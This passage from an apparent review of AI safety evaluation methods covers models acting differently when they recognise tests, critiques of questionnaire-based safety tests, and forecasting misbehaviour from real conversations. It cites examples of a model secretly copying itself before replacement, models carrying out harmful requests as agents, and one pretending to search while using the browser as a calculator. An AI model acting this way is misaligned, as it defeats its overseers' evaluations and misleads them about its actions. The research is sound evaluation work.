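These results may not apply to a model like M. Prompts caused the changes in behaviour, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that a model trained to vary its answers more cleverly might be harder to catch. The second check also needs an estimate from when the model behaved normally. If M has recognised most tests since its release, its old estimate is as inflated as its new one.

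As with probes for deception, most flags are wrong if few models alter their behaviour selectively. If 50 of 1,000 models do so, an audit that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the rest will flag 45 of those models and 95 ordinary ones. An evaluator can use an audit like this to decide which models to examine more closely, but not to correct their scores.

### Saying and doing

A model that does not detect that it is being tested may still act differently in use, because many tests only ask what it would do. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) criticises tests that judge a model's values or safety from its reply to a short description of a situation. In one test it discusses, the model plays a babysitter and has to choose between exposing the child to something lethal and keeping the child safe and entertained.

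To infer from such answers how an agent will behave, they argue, an evaluator has to make two assumptions. One is that the answers carry over to the same model inside a *scaffold*, the software that gives it tools, memory and a stream of information. The other is that its behaviour carries over from one real situation to another. Test awareness threatens the second assumption, but Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concentrate on the first, which they think people have neglected. They point to four differences between a model that answers a question and an agent at work:

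- **Inputs.** A questionnaire might say that the company will replace the model tomorrow and ask whether it would secretly copy itself. An agent would have to pick up the news from an email about a software update, among lunch plans and a fire safety policy.
- **Outputs.** The questionnaire offers a few ready-made answers, while an agent builds its own course of action from many small steps that may each look harmless.
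- **Interaction.** An agent sees the results of its actions and adapts to them.
- **Internal processing.** The scaffold prompts the agent to plan and lets it draw on stored information.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite a study in which models that usually refused harmful requests in chat often carried them out as agents, without any jailbreak. In another study they cite, standard safety training made a misaligned model behave well in chat evaluations but not in agentic tasks. Grok 4.20's results in chat and as an agent fit the same pattern. They call the evidence preliminary and accept that it is still unclear how far the answers carry over.

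Their argument is stronger against absolute scores than against rankings. If every model misbehaved more as an agent by about the same amount, a chat test would still rank the models correctly. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between resistance to jailbreaks in chat and safety on AgentHarm, which suggests that rankings partly carry over from chat to agent tasks. However, that chat test gave models real harmful requests, and a test that only asks about hypothetical choices may predict less. Psychologists accept questionnaires about extraversion because the answers correlate with how outgoing people are in life. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young ask for the same kind of evidence here, and suggest starting with models that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave, since a valid safety test should be able to identify them.

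### Making tests more like real use

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young conclude that evaluators have to put agents in realistic settings with real opportunities to misbehave. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) shows how to find out which part of a setting reveals that it is a test. The institute collected records of its own staff's work with a coding agent and ran those ordinary tasks in its test environment. If a model still suspects a test on these tasks, the cause is the environment, which evaluators can improve. If it becomes suspicious only when the task changes, the task is the cause. This suspicion may be unavoidable, because some risks arise only in high-stakes work that nobody yet gives to models, so a well-informed model would have good reason to suspect a test.

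Williams and colleagues use real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model instead of invented tasks. They cut each conversation off after a user's message and have the new model write the next reply. GPT-5.2 labelled these simulated conversations as tests far less often than it did ordinary evaluations, and at most 2.6 times as often as real traffic. The share of bad replies is used to forecast how often the new model will misbehave after release, and OpenAI can check that forecast.

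The team made such forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Where a rate later changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. For the kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts also covers, the simulation was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts. For GPT-5.4, though, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming no change from the previous model. The worst forecast was for using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search, which was 21 times as common as predicted. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the live product.

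Agents are harder to simulate because their tools depend on files and services that change. OpenAI used another language model to imitate the tools' responses. At first, a model asked to pick the real record from a pair chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing, once the imitating model could use the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only network access.

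The main obstacle to comparing companies is that each developer keeps its users' conversations private. Williams and colleagues also made forecasts using WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. These forecasts were typically off by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data, and they correctly predicted which of two OpenAI models would do better 64% of the time. Evaluators could run the same public chats through any company's model, but nobody has yet shown that the forecasts work outside OpenAI.

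Realistic samples are also unlikely to include rare disasters. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million has only about a 10% chance of including one. Evaluators therefore still need tests designed to provoke dangerous behaviour, but these are the ones GPT-5.2 most often labelled as tests.
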